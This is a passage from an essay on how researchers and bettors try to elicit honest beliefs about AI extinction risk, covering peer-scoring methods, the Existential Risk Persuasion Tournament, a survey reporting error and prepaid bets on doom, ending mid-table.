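Lehmann points out that the reciprocal group predicted the forecasts of an expert panel, whereas in the full method its two halves would predict each other's. The experts were themselves trying to match the real outcomes, and most people would assume that such a panel was more accurate than themselves. The experiment also tested effort more than honesty, because Prolific participants have no career stake in the temperature in June. A test of honesty would need a question on which people have a reason to misreport and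 the researchers know the answer.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters how each of 13 policies or policy bundles would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were similar. Since nobody can observe what the untried policies would have done, Lehmann treats the study as a demonstration of the method rather than a test of it.

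### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Someone who privately believes 20% when everyone expects 5% needs a scheme that pays for surprising other people. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does this up to a point. Respondents choose one of several fixed answers and then predict what share of the others will choose each answer. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of people who choose answer *i*, and *m*ᵢ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. If a respondent chooses answer *i* and predicts a share *g*ⱼ for each answer *j*, the score is

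ln(*x*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + *w* Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*g*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

The first term is positive if the chosen answer is more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The organiser sets the second term's weight, *w*.

The first term can reward honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about how common those opinions are. Suppose AI researchers are asked whether they put the risk of extinction above 10%. They all start out thinking it equally likely that 20% or 60% of the field would say yes. A pessimist, whose own answer is yes, should raise the probability of the 60% case to three quarters, and will predict that 50% of colleagues say yes. A sceptic should lower it to one third, and will predict 33%. If everyone else is honest, the first term comes out as follows.

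| Answer | Score if 20% are pessimists | Score if 60% are | What a pessimist expects | What a sceptic expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.59 | +0.34 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | +0.24 | −0.34 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

The pessimist expects to do better by saying yes and the sceptic by saying no, even though the organiser never finds out whether AI is dangerous.

The condition that everyone else is honest matters a great deal, because the score for admitting pessimism depends on how many others admit it. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers are pessimists, but everyone predicts that only 15% will say yes. If 30 of the pessimists admit it, each of them scores ln(0.30 / 0.15), or +0.69. If only one does, that person scores ln(0.01 / 0.15), or −2.7. The serum is therefore better than reciprocal scoring at rewarding an unexpectedly common opinion, but only when enough people report it at once. Lehmann notes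 that other researchers have found equilibria in which people lie and earn at least as much as they would by being honest. The serum also needs many respondents who share starting beliefs, but in published data sets these often differ widely.

### The promise of a reward for honesty

Researchers testing the Bayesian truth serum usually tell people that truthful answers will earn them the most, without explaining the scoring formula, so most of these tests don't test the formula itself. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and objects that the promise may be false, since truthful answers earn the most only if everyone else is honest too.

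But the promise often works. In an experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people who made real donations gave 44% of their earnings to charity. Those asked only what they would give said 77%, and those who also received the promise said 47%. Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee asked students to vote on donating to a public good. The share who voted for it was 40% when the donation was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical but came with the promise. Warning students that people tend to overstate their generosity worked as well as the promise. The promise affected only women and people new to experiments, so it might have less effect on AI researchers who know some game theory.

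Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the serum in 2012 to study misconduct in their own field. For each of ten questionable research practices, psychologists said whether they had done it, what share of their colleagues had, and what share of those colleagues would admit it. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers paid the rewards to charity. A random group received a link to Prelec's paper and an assurance that the scoring rewarded truthful answers. That group admitted to slightly more misconduct than the control group.

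Lehmann doubts that the scoring rewarded honesty. The formula relies on the bold assumption that psychologists' estimates of how common a practice is differ only because of their own conduct. And by asking how many colleagues would admit to a practice, the researchers showed that they expected some people to lie, in which case the promise to reward honesty wasn't true. The extra admissions may still be real, because few people would falsely confess to misconduct. With AI risk, it isn't obvious which way people would misreport their views. If the same promise raised AI researchers' estimates of risk, it might have made timid pessimists more candid, or led people to guess that the organisers wanted higher numbers.

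Philosophical questions are closer to AI extinction, since nobody can look up the right answers. In a study published in 2023, Philipp Schoenegger randomly assigned people from Prolific to a fixed payment or to the serum with the usual promise. The promise significantly changed the answers to four of seven questions. But a follow-up by Schoenegger and Steven Verheyen, with different questions on partly similar topics, found no effect. Lehmann adds that most peer-scoring schemes assume people have imperfect evidence about a shared truth, and that philosophical questions may not have one. Even where the promise changed people's answers, the researchers couldn't tell which answers were sincere, and the promise may just have made people think longer.

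Two experiments come closer to testing a scoring scheme itself. The first, one of Weaver and Prelec's, gave people no promise but showed them their score after each question. It asked whether they recognised various names, some of them invented, and people claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. The second, by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, fully explained the rewards of a related scheme called *peer betting*. The scheme led 10% more people to admit that they had broken safety guidance on infectious disease. A separate study of a very similar scheme found no effect on honesty.

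### Matching answers and closing prices

*Choice-matching* is another way to penalise people for misstating their beliefs. Everyone answers the extinction question and a shorter-term question whose answer will become known. People are paid partly for their own accuracy on the shorter-term question and partly for the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about extinction. A pessimist who poses as a sceptic is therefore paid partly for the accuracy of the sceptics' short-term forecasts, which the pessimist should expect to be less accurate than the pessimists'.

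The incentive disappears if pessimists and sceptics make the same near-term forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. The link between the two answers can also be hard to predict. Researchers in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to reforestation, assuming that people who wanted one would want the other. Only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and 25% thought they went in opposite directions.

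In a *self-resolving prediction market*, people trade a contract that pays its own closing price, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each trade. Siddarth Srinivasan and colleagues proved in 2023 that a trader in such a market can gain little by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. But the contract is worth only what traders think other traders will pay, like the extinction contract that people buy only to resell. If everyone expects the market to close at 5 cents, a trader who thinks the right price is 20 has no financial reason to bid it up.

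Experiments with self-resolving markets have given mixed results. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij had people trade play money on the share of black balls in an urn, and found that self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. But very few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have known which kind of market they were in. In a 78-person experiment by Christian Slamka and colleagues, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. Neither experiment used a question on which people had a public position to defend.

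### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament that applied peer scoring to forecasts about human extinction. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they worked through 59 questions, first alone and then in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and updated their forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

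The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants could earn money for short-run forecasts that came true and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability of extinction and separately predicted other participants' answers, and the organisers could score only the predictions about others.

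Participants were partly anonymous to one another. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of them recalls team-mates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". The organisers had to know who participants were to select and pay them, so the tournament protected them more from colleagues than from researchers.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
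|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of discussion, although participants could earn money by persuading each other.

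The AI experts' 3% is not far below the 5% median that AI researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey. The experts wrote under usernames and had thought about the question for much longer than 16 minutes, so it's hard to argue that experts report a noticeable risk only when the public is watching. But the tournament had no comparison group that answered under real names or without payment, so we can't tell from it how much anonymity or payment changed the answers.

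The payments also did not directly reward people for being honest about their own estimates. In that respect, the 0.38% and the 3% resemble answers to a long, well-paid survey. Even if the prize had depended on matching the other side, it would have given people little reason to change their estimates. With a penalty of $100 times the squared distance from the target, an expert who said 3% when the target was 0.38% would lose about seven cents. The lack of convergence is therefore weak evidence of conviction. One participant blamed it partly on the groups' strong identities, which may have made each side stubborn.

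The predictions about other people are more informative. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of it. If these proponents had been keeping quiet because they believed hardly anyone shared their concern, we would expect them to underestimate those forecasts. So the finding counts against pluralistic ignorance, at least within this group. It also means that paying them to match their estimate of the consensus would have lowered their answers less than paying them to match the actual consensus.

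The same people gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. That would be self-deception rather than posturing, though people would also posture more when they were less likely to be exposed. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in 30 years would also show this pattern.

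Participants who were best at predicting the others gave lower probabilities of extinction. The institute has been exploring whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting, but there is a simpler explanation. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, then the best predictors will be those whose own views are closest to the typical view, and in this tournament the typical estimate was low. A tournament full of pessimists could have produced the opposite correlation. (On questions with known outcomes, experts and superforecasters have so far been about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.)

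The medians also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading danger. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The briefing material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. An expert with no firm view could have stayed near that figure out of caution rather than to impress anyone.

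### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of AI experts that the institute started in 2025. One of the co-authors is Arvind Narayanan, who argued that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. One question set out slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The question asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

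The question had asked for a share of votes, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The paper and a post announcing the panel, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), both misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard, who spotted the error, compares it to an election forecast in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). A candidate who is expected to get 55% of the vote doesn't necessarily have a 55% chance of winning.

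The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose a panellist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panellist expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the panellist expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, because the scenarios are open to interpretation. The expected share of votes is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. Someone who believes 23% should therefore answer 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, and the same person should answer 20%.

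Inferring a belief from an answer is just as risky. On the same assumptions about the panel, someone who answered 23% would believe that the chance of rapid progress was only about 4%. The two numbers match for every possible belief only if the panel is certain to be unanimous and correct. Someone who believed the chance was 23% would then expect a share of 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0%, or 23%. Assuming a unanimous and correct panel might be fair for a volcanic eruption, but it isn't for three long descriptions of AI progress, since even in 2025 some people thought the slow scenario had already happened while others thought that scenario was close to human-level AI.

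One of the paper's authors defended the question in the discussion of Bouchard's post, saying that the institute wanted to reward accuracy and that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the panel's votes will be easy to count. The author also pointed to research on peer scoring, but granted that the paper hadn't made this reasoning clear. Ezra Karger added that predicting the panel can keep a stubborn person's opinions out of the result. In Karger's example, Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, so paying him to predict his colleagues' answers is more useful than asking what he thinks.

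That defence is reasonable if the aim is a good forecast of the panel's verdict, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what Bob believes. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will judge it correctly, or may think that the panellists will choose at random. The question also has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, since a panellist who is convinced that rapid progress is coming but expects colleagues to deny it should give a low number.

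By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the criticism did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's five main findings. But the correction couldn't show how respondents had understood the question. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misreading it as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress, so the 23% could be a mixture of beliefs and predicted votes.

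Critics of the question suggested that panellists first give their own probability of rapid progress and then, for a reward, predict how the panel would vote. The organisers could then see if a panellist gave rapid progress a 40% chance but expected few colleagues to agree. They still couldn't reward the first answer, so they would have to rely on anonymity to keep it honest.

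## Prepaid bets on human extinction

In a prepaid bet, the sceptic pays at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum only if people are still alive on an agreed date. The pessimist's gain or loss depends on whether humans go extinct, unlike a forecaster's reward under reciprocal scoring.

### The terms of three bets

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless an AI that isn't aligned with human interests ends the world before January 1, 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world hasn't ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. Anyone who inherits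 more than $200 from Yudkowsky inherits the debt.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms of a much larger bet. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had lost faith in work on existential risk and moved to animal welfare, puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year. Greg Colbourn, an investor, had said that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo or an organisation he chooses €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024.

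Colbourn has since made a second bet, this time with Caplan, who paid him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Caplan thinks this is a much better deal than his bet with Yudkowsky because the money doubles in under four years. He adds that pessimists should also prefer it, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

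### The probability at which the pessimist breaks even

Suppose a pessimist receives *X* now, spends it at once, and must repay *Y* in *T* years if humanity survives. Let *p* be the pessimist's probability of extinction by the deadline and *r* the yearly rate at which they discount future money, after inflation. The repayment they expect to make is (1 − *p*)*Y*, which is worth (1 − *p*)*Y*/(1 + *r*)ᵀ today. They break even when this equals *X*, so the break-even probability is

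*p* = 1 − *X*(1 + *r*)ᵀ / *Y*

The 2024 bet lasts 3.67 years. At a discount rate of 5%, €10,000 today is worth about €12,000 at the end, so the break-even probability is 1 − 12,000/20,000, or 40%. Someone who takes the €10,000 expects to gain only if they put the risk above 40%. The table gives break-even probabilities for all three bets at several discount rates, assuming the 2026 bet lasts three and a half years.

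| Yearly discount rate | 2017 bet | 2024 bet | 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 41% |
| 10% | below 0% | 29% | 30% |

The terms of the 2017 bet are very weak evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs. If he discounts the future at 2% a year, accepting was a good deal only if he put the risk of extinction above 35%, but at a 5% discount rate the threshold falls to 6%. At a discount rate above about 5.5%, he would gain even if he saw no risk at all, because a debt that doubles over 13 years carries interest of about 5.5% a year. Caplan described the bet as primarily one that real interest rates would stay below that figure.

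The 2024 bet is more informative because it is much shorter. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that doom would keep him from having to repay. That is above the break-even probability at every rate in the table, so accepting was consistent with what he claimed to believe. The relevant probability is that of doom by the deadline, not his overall estimate that the world was "maybe 60% doomed". He would have preferred a five-year bet but accepted a shorter one to get the first bet of its kind made.

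Longer odds would make discounting less important. A reader of Caplan's blog described paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. If the $1,000 came due after 20 years, Yudkowsky would break even if the chance of this outcome were 2.7% with a discount rate of 5%, or 1.5% with a rate of 2%. He therefore probably thought this outcome very unlikely, but that could be because he expected such an AI to kill everyone or because he doubted that anyone would build one.

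A useful bet is harder to design for someone with a more moderate view. A pessimist who puts the risk at 20% over four years, and discounts future money at 5% a year, would break even by repaying about $152 for every $100 received. That is 11% interest a year, and many people who have never thought about AI would accept a personal loan at that rate.

### What the sceptic needs to believe

The sceptic loses money if humanity dies out or the other bettor fails to repay. Grilo assumed that the €10,000 would otherwise have earned 5% a year in shares, growing by a factor of 1.20 over the period. The full repayment would be twice the original sum, so he needed to expect at least 1.20/2, or 60%, of it to arrive. He expected 90% of the potential benefits.

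That 60% has to account for the risks of both extinction and default. If Grilo thought Colbourn was 90% likely to honour the debt in a world that survived, the bet would be worth making at any risk of extinction below about 33%. Accepting it therefore doesn't show that Grilo puts the risk at one in ten million, or even that he is a sceptic. In the discussion under Grilo's post, one person who described themselves as concerned about AI offered to bet against Colbourn on similar terms. Not expecting AI to kill everyone by the end of 2027 was enough reason for them to bet.

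### The loan objection

The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on the 2017 bet, asked how it differed from any other loan and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Extinction cancels ordinary debts too, so a pessimist can get the same protection by borrowing from a bank. The bet is an expensive way to borrow, because repaying double after 3.67 years amounts to interest of about 21% a year above inflation.

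Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI strategy and governance, argued that an ordinary loan would have been better for Colbourn than the 2024 bet, whatever probability Colbourn put on extinction. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere, given it to PauseAI, and repaid about €15,000 four years later. This would cost less than the bet if the world survived, and neither debt would matter if it ended. Stein-Perlman concluded that "no beliefs make this rational for Greg".

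Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose his collateral if the lender failed. A commenter suggested that he sell half his investments and use borrowed money to double the market exposure of the rest. Colbourn pointed out that if prices then fell by half, the lender could demand its money back.

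Grilo instead answered the objection by arguing that a pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do so until further bank loans cost as much as the bet, and then take both. This makes sense for someone who has good uses for more money than they have. It also means that the terms a pessimist accepts depend partly on their access to credit. Two people with identical beliefs about AI could reasonably give Grilo different answers because a salary lets one of them borrow more cheaply.

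### Spending early and locking up the repayment

The break-even formula assumes that the pessimist spends the €10,000 and couldn't have spent that much otherwise. The pessimist gains nothing from money left unspent when the world ends. One commenter therefore argued that the bet "can't possibly be good for you" unless you plan to spend all your money before repayment is due, or expect unusually high investment returns.

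Suppose a pessimist has €20,000 in savings and wants to give €10,000 to PauseAI. Without a bet, the pessimist donates from savings and has €10,000 left. With the bet, the sceptic pays for the donation, but the pessimist has to set aside the full €20,000 for the repayment. If the world ends, PauseAI has received the same amount either way, but without the bet the pessimist also had €10,000 to spend. If the world survives, the pessimist who didn't bet has €10,000 plus whatever it has earned, while the one who bet has only the earnings on €20,000. The bet leaves the pessimist better off only if the savings more than double, whatever the probability of extinction.

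Others in the discussion said Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar point to Colbourn about locking up the repayment. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway, because he thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving beyond the next five years. Keeping that money makes him more likely to be able to repay, but it doesn't make the bet profitable, because the repayment would come out of what he was saving in case the world survived.

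Colbourn's better reply was that he expected his investments to more than double by the deadline if humanity survived, and that one success among ten start-ups, or another large rise in cryptocurrency, would be enough. If so, keeping his investments and repaying Grilo later would be cheaper than selling them in 2024 to make the donation. But someone who shared his optimism about start-ups and saw no risk from AI should have taken the bet too, so his willingness to take it is weak evidence about his view of extinction.

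A pessimist could avoid locking up money by repaying from future earnings. One commenter suggested instalments, which would let the pessimist spend everything now and start paying if the world survived. The sceptic would then have to trust that the pessimist would still have an income and be willing to pay.

### Default and enforcement

The pessimist gains most by spending everything, but the sceptic wants them to save enough to repay the money. A commenter on the 2024 bet thought this conflict made it irrational for anyone to accept such a bet in good faith. A selfish pessimist might reason that a damaged reputation matters little if the world is about to end. An altruistic one might spend the money owed to the sceptic on preventing extinction, and deal with the consequences if humanity survives, which they think unlikely.

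A pessimist who might not pay will accept the bet at a lower probability of extinction. Suppose someone with a 5% discount rate thinks they have only a 70% chance of honouring the 2024 debt if humanity survives. Their break-even probability falls from 40% to about 15%. If the chance of honouring it is below 60%, they expect to gain even if they think AI is harmless. (This is the same 60% that Grilo calculated, because at that point the sceptic's expected return is only 5% a year.)

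The risk of default is also hard to separate from the borrower's beliefs. A reader of the 2017 post predicted that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness would depend on how committed he was to his view of AI risk, and that Caplan would have to reassess that creditworthiness as the risk became clearer. A borrower who grows more afraid of extinction has less reason to save for the repayment. If a sceptic demands a larger repayment to allow for this, the terms of the bet reflect how likely the borrower is to repay as well as the risk of extinction.

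Colbourn denied that he would default. He said that even if he thought the world was 90% doomed, he would not want to imitate people "burning the commons for short term gain", the attitude he blamed for much of the danger. He preferred to offer his public reputation as security, which he valued more than the sums at stake. Grilo expected the world to look about as risky at the deadline as it did in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would probably not become desperate enough to break his word.

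Strangers had less reason to rely on his reputation. Colbourn had offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental house if necessary to pay, but the discussions kept running into the problem of guaranteeing repayment. He considered several kinds of security:

- *A house as collateral.* Someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.
- *Escrow*, in which a third party holds the money until the deadline. Both sides have to trust that party, and the pessimist can't use the money in the meantime.
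- *A smart contract*, a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays out automatically. It would need to hold far more than the debt in case the currency crashed.

Escrow and smart contracts protect the sceptic by locking up the pessimist's money, which raises the previous objection again. The 2024 bet used neither. Grilo and Colbourn added what Grilo called their "informal signatures" to a public post, and the first payment went to an organisation, which Colbourn thought made trust easier.

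A post on the same forum in March 2025 offered a legal template for a "conditional gift deed" as an alternative to wagers on AI doom. A deed is a formal written promise, and in English law it can bind the person who makes it even if they receive nothing in return. A pessimist could in principle use one to promise a gift that is due only if humanity survives. A deed might make the promise easier to enforce, although a court could still treat two matching gifts as a bet. It wouldn't help a sceptic whose opponent had already spent the money.

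### Colbourn's reason for betting

Several people in the discussion guessed that Colbourn cared more about publicity than about the financial terms. He agreed: "The major motivation is signalling, or 'putting my money where my mouth is'." He hoped the attention would persuade at least one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He chose a large sum partly because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet and he thought another would have less impact.

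Colbourn made this bet for an audience, although people propose bets as a way to get past statements shaped for one. There is no sign that he was insincere, but the break-even formula leaves out the value of the publicity to him. If the publicity was worth €2,000, his break-even probability at a 5% discount rate falls from 40% to 28%. If it was worth €5,000, the probability falls to 10%, and at about €6,700 he should have accepted even if he thought there was no risk.

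A public bet can still be good evidence if it would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. At a 5% discount rate, a person who saw no risk from AI and intended to pay would lose, in today's money, about €6,700 on the 2024 bet, $170 on the 2026 bet and $6 on the 2017 bet. A reader of Caplan's blog mocked the idea of showing sincerity about "the most weighty matters of the day" by betting trivial sums. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, which announced a different wager, similarly argued that small bets are cheap signals while larger ones force people to take more care.

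The 2024 bet is decent evidence that Colbourn cares a lot about AI risk, but much weaker evidence that he really put the risk by the deadline at about 50%. A campaigner who privately put it at 10% would expect to lose about €5,000, which is not an unusual amount to give to a cause.

One commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a test of belief when the bettor accepts a financial loss for publicity. They compared it to the investor Balaji Srinivasan's bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which he conceded in 2023. Another worried that such bets make it harder to learn what people really think. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, given a 50% chance of never repaying and the returns he hoped for.

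Colbourn wanted to bet against an "effective accelerationist", someone who favours developing AI as fast as possible and dismisses the danger. Most of the offers came from members of the effective altruism movement who already took AI risk seriously. He considered accepting some, but thought that beating people who broadly agreed with him would send a weaker message.

Yudkowsky's reason was different, but it also had little to do with the odds. In a comment under Caplan's post, he said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival in order to "exploit" Caplan's luck. The terms of the bet included the joke, requiring Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to end. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but people have since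 often cited it as the standard example of a pessimist betting on a belief.

Researchers could remove most of the audience by arranging bets privately and publishing only the totals. A pessimist who accepted a 21% loan that nobody would ever hear about would have no advocacy motive. Credit, savings and default would still be problems for such a bet.

### Why pessimists don't borrow heavily

A loan works much like a prepaid bet, so pessimists can act on their beliefs without finding an opponent. Caplan has never met a pessimist who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years, and argues that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. The essay *You can't really bet on doom* quotes a similar suspicion from the psychologist Paul Bloom. At a festival, Bloom heard a computer science professor put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99%. When Bloom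 asked afterwards whether the professor was saving for retirement or a child's education, the professor avoided the question.

How much a pessimist should borrow depends on how likely they think extinction is and how soon they expect it. The table shows the highest interest rate, above inflation, worth paying on a loan that is spent immediately and due in ten years. The rates are for a borrower who would discount the future at 2% a year if there were no risk of extinction.

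| Probability of extinction within ten years | Highest rate worth paying |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 99% | 62% |

Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the risk within a decade is a little above 10% should be willing to pay about one percentage point more in interest than someone who sees no risk. Most unsecured loans have interest rates more than 3.1 percentage points above inflation, so this person has no reason to borrow heavily, and Caplan's observation is no evidence against their sincerity. The observation is a reasonable challenge to Bloom's professor, who should be glad to borrow even at credit card rates.

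Saving also changes little unless the perceived risk of extinction is high. Suppose someone divides a fixed sum between spending now and spending in retirement, values each doubling of their spending equally, and earns no interest. With no risk of extinction, they should save half. If they put the risk of extinction before retirement at 20%, they should save 44%, a change that nobody looking at their finances would notice. At 80%, they should save only 17%.

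Pessimists often reply that they have to plan for survival because their savings will matter only if they survive. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) put the question to LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, and the first two replies were both against cutting back. One commenter wrote that a person who expects an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. That is a reason to save something, but it doesn't explain why such a person would save as much as everyone else.

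*You can't really bet on doom* offers better explanations for pessimists' unchanged behaviour. People who receive a fatal diagnosis mostly make only moderate changes to their non-medical spending, yet few observers would conclude that they don't believe their doctors. Pessimists also risk getting the timing wrong. Someone who spends all their savings expecting catastrophe by 2030 will be poor if it comes in 2032, and much poorer if it never comes. And many pessimists would rather spend money on preventing extinction than on enjoying themselves, so an observer should look at their donations and careers as well as their debts.

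The essay emphasizes social pressure most. Conventional people find someone less credible if they have spent their pension on a farewell tour and a bunker, so a pessimist who wants to influence officials has a reason to keep saving and wear a suit. If that is right, personal finances are also partly for show, so outsiders can't treat them as a private record of belief.

Some pessimists do change their plans. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Given that belief, the decision makes financial sense, because a 50% risk over ten years is roughly a 6.7% risk each year, which more than cancels a 5% return on shares. Soares is a prominent campaigner and told a journalist about his decision, so this too was said to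 an audience. But a decade without retirement contributions is a much larger sacrifice than the $6 a disbeliever would have lost on the 2017 bet.

### Choosing between money now and money later

Researchers can test belief in a coming end of the world without asking anyone to repay anything. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) studied members of a religious group who expected the world to end on May 21, 2011, varying the size of cash prizes payable before and after that date. Changing the prizes didn't change the members' answers, so the researchers concluded that the members' beliefs were extreme and sincere.

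If the choice were, for example, between $50 before the date and $500 after it, then ignoring discounting, the earlier payment would be better only for someone who put the chance of the end above 90%. With the date so close, ordinary impatience would explain little of a preference for the $50. The members' choices were good evidence of what they believed, even though they were wrong about the date.

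This design would solve several problems with the AI bets. The researcher pays in both cases, so the participant can't default and doesn't have to lock up any money. The choice can also be private. No published experiment appears to have tried it with people who fear AI, perhaps because few of them name a date and even fewer are close to certain. For a choice in December 2026 between $100 now and $200 at the start of 2030, the break-even probability of extinction is about 42% at a 5% discount rate, which would be too high to detect someone who puts the risk at 20%. Offering $145 in 2030 would lower it to 20%, but then a moderately impatient sceptic would also take the $100.

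Researchers could partly correct for impatience by offering sceptics the same choices and comparing the two groups. In their 2012 working paper, Augenblick and colleagues thank Family Radio, the broadcaster behind the prophecy, and a Seventh-day Adventist church for access to their members. The Adventists presumably served as the comparison group.

Savings are still a problem, because a pessimist who wants to spend more before the end can take the later $200 and spend $100 of savings today. If the world survives, they are better off than if they had taken the $100 now, and if it doesn't, they have spent the same amount. In theory, a careful pessimist with savings should therefore make the same choice as a sceptic. The test works only if people consider the choice between the two payments separately from the rest of their finances. They may well do that for $100, but probably not for a sum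 large enough to compete with a career.

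## Bets between pessimists and sceptics on nearer events

A prepaid bet on extinction is partly a loan, so its terms depend on the pessimist's credit as well as their beliefs. Pessimists and sceptics can avoid that problem by betting on an event both expect to survive. Nobody then has to pay in advance, and the winner can spend the money. But the bet has to be on something other than extinction, such as a boom, a crash or a smaller disaster, and people who fear AI equally may disagree about how likely those are.

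### What the odds show

In 2025 Remmelt and Marcus, two users of an online forum for effective altruists, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000 if it does, and Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000 if it doesn't. The break-even probability is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7%, so Remmelt probably puts the chance of a crash above that and Marcus probably puts it below. The odds give only a bound on what each of them believes, and would suit estimates of 17% and 16% as well as 90% and zero.

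In this case both men also published their estimates, roughly 25% for Remmelt and 4% for Marcus. Any odds between those figures would have looked profitable to both, so the 16.7% implied by the bet was neither man's estimate. By their own estimates, Remmelt could expect to gain $2,500 and Marcus $3,800.

Even the bound holds only if the bettors care only about the money and value it equally whatever happens. Remmelt calls the bet a hedge. If the market crashes, he intends to give his winnings to someone who will organise communities to resist the weakened AI companies, so a dollar may be worth more to him after a crash. Either man might also value the publicity. The table shows how such motives would change the bounds.

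| Assumption | Remmelt gains by accepting above | Marcus gains by accepting below |
|---|---|---|
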